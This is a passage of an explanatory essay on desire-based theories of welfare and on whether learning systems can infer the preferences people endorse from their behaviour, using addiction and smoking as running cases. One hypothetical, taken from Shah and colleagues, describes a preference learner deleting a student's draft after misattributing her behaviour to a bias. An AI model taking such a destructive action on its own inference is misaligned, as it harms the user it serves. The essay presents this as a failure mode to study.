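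Suppose the morning desire has strength 10, and your wish to be free of the addiction has strength 2 each day. Each day then adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the value of your life. Over thirty years the drug adds 87,600, although you never enjoyed an injection or wanted to be an addict.

Parfit rejects the simplest way to turn second-order desires into a test of true preference, which is to leave out any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Suppose you are in great pain and strongly want it to stop. You would also prefer not to have that desire, because the state wouldn't be painful if you didn't dislike it. A theory repaired with this test would therefore leave out your desire for the pain to stop, and imply that being in great pain can't be bad for you.

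Frankfurt's second-order volitions offer a way to handle the pain case. A man with a toothache would rather not have the desire to be rid of it, but while he has that desire, he wants it to move him to see a dentist. A theory that excluded only desires people do not want to be moved by would keep his. However, it would also wrongly keep your desire for the morning injection. You wish you weren't addicted, but since you are, and since waiting an hour would hurt, you are content to let the desire move you.

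Parfit's solution is to count only "global" preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, both before the first injection and after it. The desire you have each morning does not count, because you already considered all those mornings when you formed your preference about the life. Nora can use the same method by comparing a life as a smoker with a life as a non-smoker, including the cravings, the pleasure after meals and the likely illnesses. Her preference between these lives has authority because she has considered more of what is at stake. This authority does not depend on the preference's level, since the preference need not be a desire about a desire.

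The word "global" is hard to define. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, observes that an injection on a particular morning is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so your desire for it is global too. But a young man's hope of becoming a philosopher is not about his whole life, though few desires seem larger. Heathwood notes that Parfit sometimes seems to mean a desire that no higher-order desire opposes, but that version may bring back the problem about pain.

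Heathwood also doubts that the drug case is possible. According to Parfit's account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. You strongly want the injection and still want it while you know you are getting it, so it should be pleasant. And if it is pleasant, harmless and always available, Heathwood can't see how it differs from a daily coffee that a friend taught you to love. Your wish not to be addicted would then resemble the guilt of someone with a severe religious upbringing who enjoys innocent pleasures every day. It would be best to lose the guilt, and next best to keep the pleasures and put up with the guilt.

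This objection is strongest if your desire is for the experience of being injected. But a person can want an event without wanting how it feels. Someone who compulsively checks the front door wants it to be locked and takes no pleasure in turning the handle. If the morning desire is like that, Parfit's case is possible and the Summative theory still gives the wrong answer. Nora's cigarettes are different because she enjoys some of them, so a defender of global preferences should not infer from Parfit's case that smoking is worthless to her.

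People's preferences about their lives may also depend on which life they lead. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* when he could have gone to a party. He is glad he stayed, but he would also have been glad if he had gone, so his lack of regret doesn't show that he chose the better evening. He suggests comparing how strong the two preferences would be. If Nora would be mildly glad to have carried on smoking but very glad to have stopped, stopping is better for her. This comparison is sensible when the two Noras are otherwise alike, but it is less convincing in an example of Heathwood's. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will make you want them all. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you if it satisfied more of the desires you would then have, but he would still turn it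 down and doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

### Preferences among preferences

Richard Jeffrey, in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), showed how to write Frankfurt's idea in the language of decision theory. His theory ranks propositions, and a proposition can be about anything, including what somebody prefers. Let S be the proposition that Nora smokes today and A the proposition that she abstains, and suppose that she now prefers smoking but wishes she didn't. With ≻ for "is preferred to":

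S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

In the second line, she would rather prefer abstaining to smoking than prefer smoking to abstaining. This doesn't contradict the first line, because she is comparing two actions in the first and two states of mind in the second.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition X is the average value of the ways in which X could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is if X is true:

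des(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here w is a complete possibility and u(w) is its value to Nora. Some invented figures show that both lines can be true at once.

| What Nora prefers | What she does | Probability | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smokes | 0.90 | 2 |
| Smoking | Abstains | 0.05 | 0 |
| Abstaining | Smokes | 0.01 | 1 |
| Abstaining | Abstains | 0.04 | 4 |

Smoking has a desirability of (0.90 × 2 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.91, or about 1.99. Abstaining has a desirability of (0.05 × 0 + 0.04 × 4) / 0.09, or about 1.78, so she prefers to smoke. Preferring to smoke has a desirability of 1.89 and preferring to abstain has one of 3.40, so she would prefer to prefer abstaining. In this example, she is miserable going without cigarettes while she wants them, but would happily go without them if she stopped wanting them.

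Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) has a richer version. Sen wanted economics to make room for morality and commitment, which a single ranking of outcomes cannot separate from self-interest. He takes a set of possible actions and ranks the different ways of ranking them. Nora can smoke twenty, three or no cigarettes a day, and there are six ways to rank these options without ties. Her first choice among the six might be none, three, twenty, and her second choice three, none, twenty. She likes both better than her actual ranking, which is twenty, three, none. Jeffrey's two lines don't record her second choice, which a learner would want to know if she turned out to be unable to quit completely. Sen's format also doesn't require her to compare all six rankings.

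Economists have taken the idea further. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economic models should distinguish the preferences people identify with from those they don't. Ji, in *Preference over preferences*, defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. The later version, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (2026), opens with a quarrel about dirty dishes, in which a husband asks why his wife didn't just tell him to wash them and she replies that he should want to. In Ji's model, someone evaluating a choice cares about both its outcome and the preference it reveals for the chosen option over the available alternatives. Nora might likewise value refusing a cigarette with a full packet in front of her more than going without because the shop was shut. Ji's definition makes second-order preferences much easier to observe. But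 it covers only behaviour, so it leaves out part of what a woman wants if she refuses every cigarette but also wishes she didn't crave them.

There is an argument that Jeffrey's two lines cannot both be true of anyone who is even minimally rational, because such a person must prefer the preferences she already has.

1. If Nora prefers smoking to abstaining, then smoking is better by her own lights, with everything she cares about taken into account.
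2. She cares about having a preference only because of what it would lead her to do.
3. A preference for smoking would lead her to smoke, and a preference for abstaining would lead her to abstain.
4. So she would rather have the preference that leads to what is better by her lights, and that is her present preference for smoking.

The reasoning is valid, and the table can illustrate it. Suppose smoking has a value of 2 and abstaining a value of 1, whatever she prefers. With the same probabilities, the preference for smoking has an expected value of about 1.95 and the preference for abstaining 1.20, so she now prefers the preference she has. The opposite result depended entirely on her caring about the craving for its own sake.

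One natural objection to the second premise is that people care about their desires apart from the actions they lead to. A craving can ruin an afternoon even if it is never acted on, and Frankfurt's physician wants a craving because it would help him understand his patients. But these counterexamples don't make Jeffrey's description of the unwilling addict adequate. A man who prefers coffee but is offered £1,000 to prefer tea will wish he preferred tea. He fits both lines of Jeffrey's description, yet he is not at all estranged from his love of coffee. Preferring to have a different preference can therefore be rational, but it is not enough for the kind of conflict Frankfurt had in mind.

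The third premise is false for weak-willed people. Nora might prefer abstaining, light a cigarette anyway, and have good reason to doubt that changing her preferences would change what she does.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, where "preference" can mean two things. If a preference is an overall judgement of what is better, the unwilling addict prefers to abstain and acts against his preference, so Jeffrey's first line is false of him. If a preference is whatever moves someone to act, the first line is true, but it no longer follows that the addict judges taking the drug to be better. The argument is a good reason not to use a single relation for both lines, but it does not show that a rational person must be content with her cravings. One remedy is to use two symbols, one for what moves her and one for what she judges best, which is close to Watson's separation of motivation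 and values.

Even with a satisfactory notation, second-order preferences may have a narrower use than they seem to. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that they bear only on actions that would change or maintain first-order preferences, and that they neither override those preferences nor give them extra weight when someone is pursuing ordinary ends. On this view, Nora's wish not to want cigarettes is a reason to pay for a clinic that treats cravings, but not a reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. A learner that deleted the craving from its records would be going too far. In practice the two kinds of action overlap, because each refusal may weaken her habit a little. The distinction would still matter for someone whose craving never weakened however often she refused.

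### Why improve the attitudes first?

Subjectivists about welfare hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. As Sobel puts it, her desires ground what is good for her rather than merely track it. Yet most subjectivists appeal to desires she doesn't have but would have if she knew more. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what entitles them to do this.

He compares the procedure to reading a watch, in an analogy that Sobel recounts. It makes sense to change the battery before consulting a watch, because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, that reason would disappear. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Nora before asking what is good for her if there is an independent fact about it that she might miss. If her attitudes determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what is wrong with the ones she already has.

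Subjectivists can say that idealised desires give more believable verdicts than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but regards idealising only to get the right answers as ad hoc. Subjectivists can also point out that people try to imagine their options fully before deciding what is good for them, a defence that Lewis suggested. Enoch replies that people do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value are in a better position to justify idealising. As Sobel remarks, several leading subjectivists present their theories this way.

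Sobel himself replies that the independent fact to get right is about the option, not its value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester gives her water between flavours, varies the order and makes sure that she hasn't just brushed her teeth. The tester doesn't need a view about which flavour she ought to like. The precautions are there so that she responds to the taste of the ice cream and not to the toothpaste. In the same way, information lets a person respond to what an option would really be like. If she wants something only because she misunderstands it, then in a sense she wants what she imagines and not the thing itself. A subjectivist therefore has good reason to give more authority to desires based on an accurate understanding of their objects.

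This seems a good answer to the charge that idealising is arbitrary, but it does not justify every standard that subjectivists have proposed. It supports telling Nora the truth about light cigarettes and helping her imagine life as a non-smoker. It doesn't support making her more like her friend, because self-control is not information about cigarettes. Nor does it clearly support discarding a desire because it fades the fortieth time she hears facts she understood the first time. Sobel also acknowledges that a perfect forecast of every option may be impossible. Nobody can experience all of her possible first kisses, since after a few she can no longer find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never been kissed. For the same reason, Nora, who has smoked, can't find out what life is like for a woman of forty-six who never has.

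Refusing to idealise does not remove the question either. Sobel quotes a note in which Enoch discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle, who gives special weight to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. These are actual desires, so Noggle isn't idealising, but Enoch asks why some actual desires should count and others should not. Someone who relies on Nora's present endorsement must answer him, just as Railton must. They can't use Sobel's answer, because a person can identify with a desire that rests on a complete misunderstanding of its object. Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require attitudes to be idealised, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

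Some theorists gave up the claim that informed desires determine a person's good. Henry Sidgwick suggested in the nineteenth century that a person's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of his options. Parfit points out that people who quote this suggestion rarely notice that Sidgwick went on to reject it, preferring to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This excludes cases like John Rawls's man who knows all the facts and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. But it also brings in a standard that does not come from the man himself, so a learner that used it would no longer be acting only on what he endorses.

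### The hedonist's answer

Hedonists can answer Enoch's question by saying that people should inform themselves before choosing because informed people are better at predicting what they will enjoy. On this view, a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and her desires are like the watch, a useful but fallible instrument for finding it. Whether she endorses those desires makes no difference in itself to her good.

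A hedonist would add up what Nora gets from smoking, including the pleasure after meals and the relief of each craving, and subtract the bad mornings, the pain of any illness and the pleasures she would miss by dying early. Nora's shame about smoking counts, because shame is unpleasant. Her wish to be rid of the craving counts only if leaving it unsatisfied makes her feel worse. The hedonist can judge Parfit's drug the same way, without distinguishing orders of desire, defining "global" or imagining a better-informed addict. If the injections are neither pleasant nor painful, they add nothing, and the inconvenience of carrying supplies makes the addict slightly worse off.

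Hedonists disagree about whether pleasure is a distinctive kind of feeling. Parfit doubts that quenching a great thirst and solving an intellectual problem have any such feeling in common. He prefers a version called preference-hedonism, on which an experience is better for someone the more they want it while having it. This view can allow for Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Only desires about one's present experiences matter on this view, whether or not the person approves of those desires.

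The main objection to hedonism is that people care about more than their experiences. Parfit wants not to be deceived, and thinks it may well be bad for him if his friends deceive him, even if he never finds out. A hedonist can reply that deception usually leads to unhappiness eventually, so people have learned to dislike it even in the rare cases where it would not. This explanation is reasonable, but it will not persuade someone who still wants the truth after hearing it. Hedonism also implies that a pill that removed Nora's regret would do her as much good as one that removed her craving, provided her health and all her other feelings were the same. Many people who regret smoking would think that the first pill had not given them what they wanted.

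## Can a learner recover endorsed preferences from what people do?

People rarely tell a video service or a shopping assistant which of their desires they endorse, but they leave a long record of what they watched, bought and skipped. A learner that aims to serve their endorsed preferences has to infer them from that record or find other evidence.

### Working backwards from choices

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In chess, for example, a win might be worth 1 and a loss −1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement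 Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists independently developed very similar mathematics.

The method needs a model of how a person gets from rewards to actions. In a situation s the person takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new situation s′ with some probability. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. The total value of an action is then

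Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the best course of action from s′ onwards. A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people don't, so most versions assume that people merely tend to choose better actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

The number α measures how reliably people choose actions with higher reward. The learner tries out a reward function, calculates how someone with those rewards would behave, and adjusts the rewards until the calculated behavior matches the recorded behavior as closely as possible.

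Learning preferences from behaviour can work well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Few people wish they had different preferences about their route to work, so the gap between wanting and endorsing hardly matters there.

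Suppose someone uses a drug on 27 days out of 30, and each day is a separate choice with no later effects. Let Δ be how much more reward he gets from using than from abstaining, and let α > 0 measure how reliably he chooses the option with more reward. The learner models his probability of using as 1 / (1 + exp(−αΔ)). For this to equal 0.9, αΔ must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Since Δ is then positive, the learner concludes that he prefers to use, whatever he thinks of the habit.

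The conclusion gets worse if the learner also knows that the drug is harmful. Suppose α is 1 and each use reduces his later reward by 5 units through worse health. The learner must then infer that using brings him 7.2 units at the time, for a net gain of 2.2. If the harm rises to 20 units and he uses just as often, the estimate rises to 22.2. An addict who has lost his job and his home to the drug would look like someone who values it enormously, because the method assumes that he accepted those losses in exchange for using it.

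### When the answer comes out as pleasure

Whether the learner decides that the man uses the drug for pleasure depends on what its designer allows it to consider. Designers often build a reward function out of features, each with its own weight:

r(a) = w₁ · pleasure(a) + w₂ · health(a) + w₃ · company(a)

If pleasure is the only feature, the learner can explain the 27 days only by pleasure, so it will infer that pleasure is all the man wants. But the designer built that conclusion in from the start. If several features always occur together, because he only uses the drug with friends and always enjoys it, the learner can work out their combined weight from the record but not the weight of each.

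To conclude that a drug user values only pleasure, a learner would need to see choices in which pleasure varies separately from other goods. Suppose he used the drug as often alone as in company, dropped it whenever something more pleasant was available, and ignored its effects on his health. The learner would then estimate that he gives health and company almost no weight. A choice like Freud's refusal of painkillers would be evidence against this conclusion. The learner would also need to measure pleasure independently of his choices, since people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

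Even this evidence would show only that the man pursues nothing but pleasure. It would not show that nothing else is good for him, unless only what a person pursues is good for him. He might also wish that he cared about other things.

### Plans that people abandon

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit to explain what goes wrong when a learner treats every departure from rationality as random noise. A model might predict her smoking very accurately and still fail to identify what she values. They therefore include particular human failings in the model of how people choose, so that the learner can infer the failings and the preferences together. They concentrate on false beliefs and on hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward so much more when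 it is near that they abandon their earlier plans.

In their model, a person who considers a reward d steps in the future multiplies its value by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k controls how steeply the value falls. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 to her, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. But if she has to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are 100/31, or about 3.23, and 110/32, or about 3.44. She now prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives she changes her mind and takes the $100.

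The reversal comes from the shape of the curve. With k = 1, the two payments are equally attractive when the smaller one is nine days away, since 100/10 and 110/11 are both 10. She prefers the larger payment before that point and the smaller one after it. Someone who discounts exponentially, multiplying a payment's value by the same factor for each day of delay, never reverses. The second payment is always one day later than the first, so its value relative to the first never changes.

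People who discount hyperbolically can differ in how well they foresee their own behaviour. A naive agent assumes that her future self will value everything as she does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts her future choices correctly. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who are looking for somewhere to eat. Both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop, but the shortest route to the café goes past a donut shop.

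Suppose, for example, that k is 1. A donut gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, for a total of 4. Lunch at the café gives nothing on arrival and 14 one step later. Alice starts five steps from the donut shop and eight from the café. At that distance, the donut has a discounted value of 10/6 − 6/7, or about 0.81, and the café has 14/10 = 1.4, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the donut's value is 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the value of the café, three steps further on, is 14/5 = 2.8, so she goes in and eats a donut.

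Beth is sophisticated and knows that this would happen to her. She takes a route that is two steps longer but avoids the shop. The café is now worth 14/12, or about 1.17, which is still better than a donut. Alice and Beth have the same preferences and discount rate, but eat at different places.

The learner has to reason backward from the route to the person. It considers many possible people, with different preferences, beliefs, discount rates, levels of noise and degrees of foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them would probably have taken the observed route. For Alice's route, Evans and colleagues find that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, or she would not have set out for the café. But she can't value it much more, because then she would have walked past the donuts.

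In another example, the same person chooses the donut chain for two lunches and the café for a third, reaching the café by the roundabout route. A standard learner treats the café visit as noise and infers that this person prefers donuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and the probability rises if one assumes from the start that very noisy choices are less likely. The detour is stronger evidence than a count of meals would suggest, because someone who preferred donuts would have had no reason to make it.

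Evans and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make the same inferences. When 50 people judged the three lunches, 54 per cent thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It also can't be compared directly with the model's 0.59, because the share of people who hold an opinion is different from one observer's confidence in it. Still, if people had judged by the number of meals, nearly all of them would have said that the person preferred donuts.

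In the other two tests, people favoured temptation as an explanation only when they already had evidence of what the person preferred. In one, 120 people first saw two earlier lunches at which the person went to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the other, 71 people explained one of the routes without seeing any earlier lunches. They were more likely to mention ordinary preferences or false beliefs, for instance that the person headed for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

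### Which self does the discounting hide?

In the model, a person's preferences are her undiscounted utilities, and discounting is a bias that distorts her choices. Nothing in the data supports that distinction. The same woman wants $110 next month at one time and $100 today at another. Evans and colleagues favor her long-term choice because they built the model to treat k, the discount rate, as a distortion of her preferences rather than one of them.

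This is often reasonable. Many people who eat the donut later wish they hadn't. But an 85-year-old who enjoys his donuts, has thought about his health and sees no point in planning far ahead may discount the future steeply and approve of doing so. If his choices looked like Alice's, the model would class him as giving in to temptation. The model has no variable for what he approves of, so observing more of his lunches could not correct the mistake.

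Hyperbolic discounting also describes a different conflict from the one that interested Frankfurt. Alice wants the café at noon and the donut at a quarter past, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving even as he gives in to it. A wanton could also discount hyperbolically, making plans and dropping them without ever caring which desire prevailed. A reversal over time is some evidence of an unwilling addict, because regret often accompanies it, but either can occur without the other.

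A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes no bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

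Commitment devices provide another kind of data. For example, a smoker may put down a deposit that she will lose if she smokes, paying in advance to restrict her own choices.

### Different wants, identical behaviour

Even when people choose perfectly, their behaviour fits more than one reward function. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the extreme case, in which every action brings the same reward and so every possible behaviour is optimal. In a less extreme case, raising or lowering the value of every option in a situation by the same amount leaves the choice among them unchanged. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), only this second kind of ambiguity remains if the learner knows how the environment works, how the person discounts future rewards, and that the person's choices follow the standard rule. It does no harm if the learner only has to work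 out what such a person should do in the same environment.

A more serious problem arises when the learner does not know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The learner observes only the behaviour, p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because p can produce the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

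Take a man who uses a drug at every opportunity. Each row of this table accounts for everything he does.

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To use the drug | He always does what he most wants |
| To abstain | He always does what he least wants |
| Nothing in particular | He uses the drug regardless of what he wants |
| To abstain | He acts sensibly until a craving strikes |

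All four rows make the same predictions, so watching him for longer won't show which is right. Watching him elsewhere won't either, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever he does there. Most people would still dismiss the second and third rows as silly, and would take the first to describe a willing addict and the last an unwilling one.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would mislead the learner. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that already describes what the man does needs only a very short addition to say that he wants exactly what he does. The explanation in the last row needs a much longer one, which must include what sets off his cravings, how strong they are and how he behaves between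 them. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner, as in the second row, also adds almost no length. A learner that favoured short explanations would therefore tend to pass over the one that most people find natural, and could not reliably tell a person's wants from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about opposites, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the natural explanation is more complicated than the others, and support this with mostly qualitative arguments, such as how much detail an accurate account of human biases would need. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the natural explanation were about as simple as the others, a learner couldn't identify it by simplicity alone.

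The theorem also means that behaviour can neither prove nor refute the view that people want only pleasure, because both hedonists and their opponents can fit any choice by adjusting the planner. A hedonist can say that Freud wanted only pleasure when he refused the painkillers, but was bad at getting it. An opponent can say that a man who spends his life on pleasures wants something nobler and keeps failing to pursue it.

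People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. The rule that a person's true preferences are the ones he endorses would be one such assumption. It would rule out some rows of the table, but only if the learner had evidence of endorsement that did not itself depend on the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the learner can just ask people how rational they are, because their answers vary with trivial things like the order of the questions.

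Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions are enough to infer preferences from behavior. They replaced a fixed model of human failings with a neural network that learned how simulated people plan on small grids containing good and bad places to go. To avoid mistaking what these people wanted for its opposite, they either assumed the people were close to optimal or let the network see some tasks where their goals were already known. Learning the failings helped compared with assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed this benefit.

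An addict does not easily fit the assumption that people act almost optimally, or the assumption that they plan the same way in every activity. His drug use is probably where he is furthest from optimal. His goals in other activities may be obvious, and a learner could use them to infer how he plans there, but this helps interpret his drug use only if he plans the same way in both. He may do his accounts carefully and still be unable to resist drugs, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

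Even if psychologists could describe a person's irrationality exactly, a learner could not always recover that person's preferences from their behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that knowing both the planner and the behaviour is enough to deduce the rewards. That is true of some planners, but Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters is generally consistent with too many different rewards.

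Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership or go home, and who, after buying it, can exercise or go home. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, the later benefit of exercise 30, and going home 0. A reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). At the outset, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. They also describe a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises even though she would now prefer to go home.

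A second set of rewards, invented for comparison, shows that the learner can't tell whether the person values exercise, even if it knows that she is naive and knows her exact discount rate.

| | She values fitness | She likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| How buying looks to her at the start | 1 | 1 |
| How exercising looks to her at the gym | −1 | −1 |
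| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Both women also see going home the same way, so they would buy memberships and skip exercise at the same rates, even if their choices were noisy. On the long view, one needs help getting to the treadmill and the other should be left alone.

Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in nearly every environment with a fixed end. For any set of rewards, there is another that produces the same behaviour under one discount rate but calls for a different course of action under another, provided that the two rates treat the next step differently. Removing a hyperbolic discount is a change of this kind, so the result applies to what Evans and colleagues set out to do. Their model reaches definite probabilities partly because they chose which preferences to consider and what prior probability to give each.

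Observing behavior in other settings can help here, unlike with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the benefit of exercise were immediate, the woman who values fitness would stay and exercise, while the one who likes buying memberships would still go home. But a drug user may never be in a setting that would distinguish the possibilities, and a system shouldn't withdraw his supply just to find out.

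In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. They consider someone who is still finding out, such as a new drug user who doesn't yet know what the drug does to him. They assume either that his total shortfall grows more and more slowly or that his choices approach the standard noisy rule. In each case they prove that some learning methods come with guarantees, or that no guarantee is possible. These results address inexperience, which may not be the unwilling addict's problem, since he may have used the drug for years.

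### Three drug users and a statement of regret

Since behaviour cannot distinguish the three people who use the drug on 27 days out of 30, a learner has to start with some estimate of how common each type is. Let the probabilities be 0.5 that a user is unwilling, 0.3 that he is willing and 0.2 that he is a wanton. These numbers, like the others in the calculation, are invented. Bayes' rule then says how to revise them after some evidence E:

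P(type | E) = P(E | type) · P(type) / P(E)

The record of drug use is equally probable for all three types, so it leaves their probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another thirty days of records, or another thirty years, wouldn't change them either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the general point with two physical theories that always give the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either one to make predictions. But the choice between hypotheses that predict the same data does matter for a system that acts on someone's behalf.

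Now suppose the user says he regrets his habit, and that 80 per cent of unwilling users say this, compared with 10 per cent of willing users and 20 per cent of wantons, who may feel bad the morning after without endorsing or rejecting their desire. Multiplying each percentage by the corresponding prior gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.47, gives a probability of 0.85 that he is an unwilling user, 0.06 that he is a willing one and 0.09 that he is a wanton.

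The result depends heavily on how honest the willing users are. If half of them claim to feel regret, perhaps because they think a doctor expects it, the three products are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04, which add up to 0.59.

| | Before any evidence | After the drug record | After a statement of regret | If half of willing users profess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
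| Willing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Wanton | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A learner that helped people quit whenever they expressed regret would misjudge about one person in seven on the original figures, and nearly one in three on the revised ones. It can't tell from the statements alone which figures are right, because measuring how often willing users claim to feel regret requires knowing which users are willing, and that is what the learner was trying to find out.

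Asking the user again helps less than it would if his answers were independent. A second, independent statement of regret would raise the probability that he is unwilling from 0.85 to about 0.97, but a willing user who says he is sorry to please his doctor will probably say so again. A question that willing and unwilling users answer differently, even when both want to make a good impression, would give better evidence, and a system that can hold a conversation has more chances to ask one.

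Even a sincere statement of regret is evidence only of a second-order attitude. A learner would need separate likelihoods to infer whether the user would stand by that attitude after thinking it through.

### Armstrong's plan for combining desires and meta-preferences

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a way round the impossibility result he had proved with Mindermann. Behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, so his proposal also uses the person's thoughts. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", she compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls such a comparison a partial preference. Counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, which he makes openly, and the rest of the proposal builds on it.

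The system would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, or by predicting how the person would answer them. The questions have to be short because a long one can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. The system would weight each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, group similar ones, extend them to situations the person has never thought about, and add them up into a single utility function.

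Meta-preferences adjust the weights of other preferences. Suppose that the user who hates his habit has a craving with a weight of 10 and a desire to abstain with a weight of 6. Without any adjustment, the system would get him the drug. If his wish to be rid of the craving is strong enough to cut its weight to 3, the system will help him abstain. If he has only a vague feeling that he ought to cut down, the weight may fall only to 8, and the system will still get him the drug. Armstrong intends this result, because higher-order preferences have no automatic authority in his scheme and a weak one need not override a strong desire. The system works from the top down, so preferences about meta-preferences adjust the meta-preferences before those adjust the desires below them.

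This avoids part of Watson's objection, because a desire does not take priority simply because it is about another desire. It also differs from Frankfurt's view, which excludes from the ranking any desire the person rejects as alien. But Parfit's objection about pain may still apply, since a system that lowered the weight of every unwanted desire would be less likely to find a dentist for a man with a toothache. Armstrong could answer that the man's other preferences about pain would outweigh the adjustment, but whether they would depends on the weights.

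The user who has never considered his craving has no meta-preference to adjust the craving's weight, so the system would supply the drug unless a question prompted him to form a meta-preference. Armstrong's scheme therefore gives a definite answer for all three users, which a standard based on actual endorsement could not.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but doubts that so much of it should be designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, then got much better results from larger models with fewer hand-made parts. Armstrong's proposal has separate rules for collecting, grouping, extending and weighting preferences, and a larger model with fewer such rules may likewise work better.

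A more specific problem raised in the essay is how to obtain partial preferences at all. To extract the comparison in someone's mind, a system would need to understand people in terms of beliefs and desires, much as other people do. A system trained only to predict behaviour might learn a more detailed description of people in which nothing corresponds to a desire. If finding the partial preferences is most of the problem, a procedure for adding them up solves only the easier part. One commenter on the essay replies that any very capable system will have to extend concepts well to new cases, and that it could ask people about cases where its interpretations conflict. The essay's author doubts that people's answers would be reliable enough for situations far from ordinary life.

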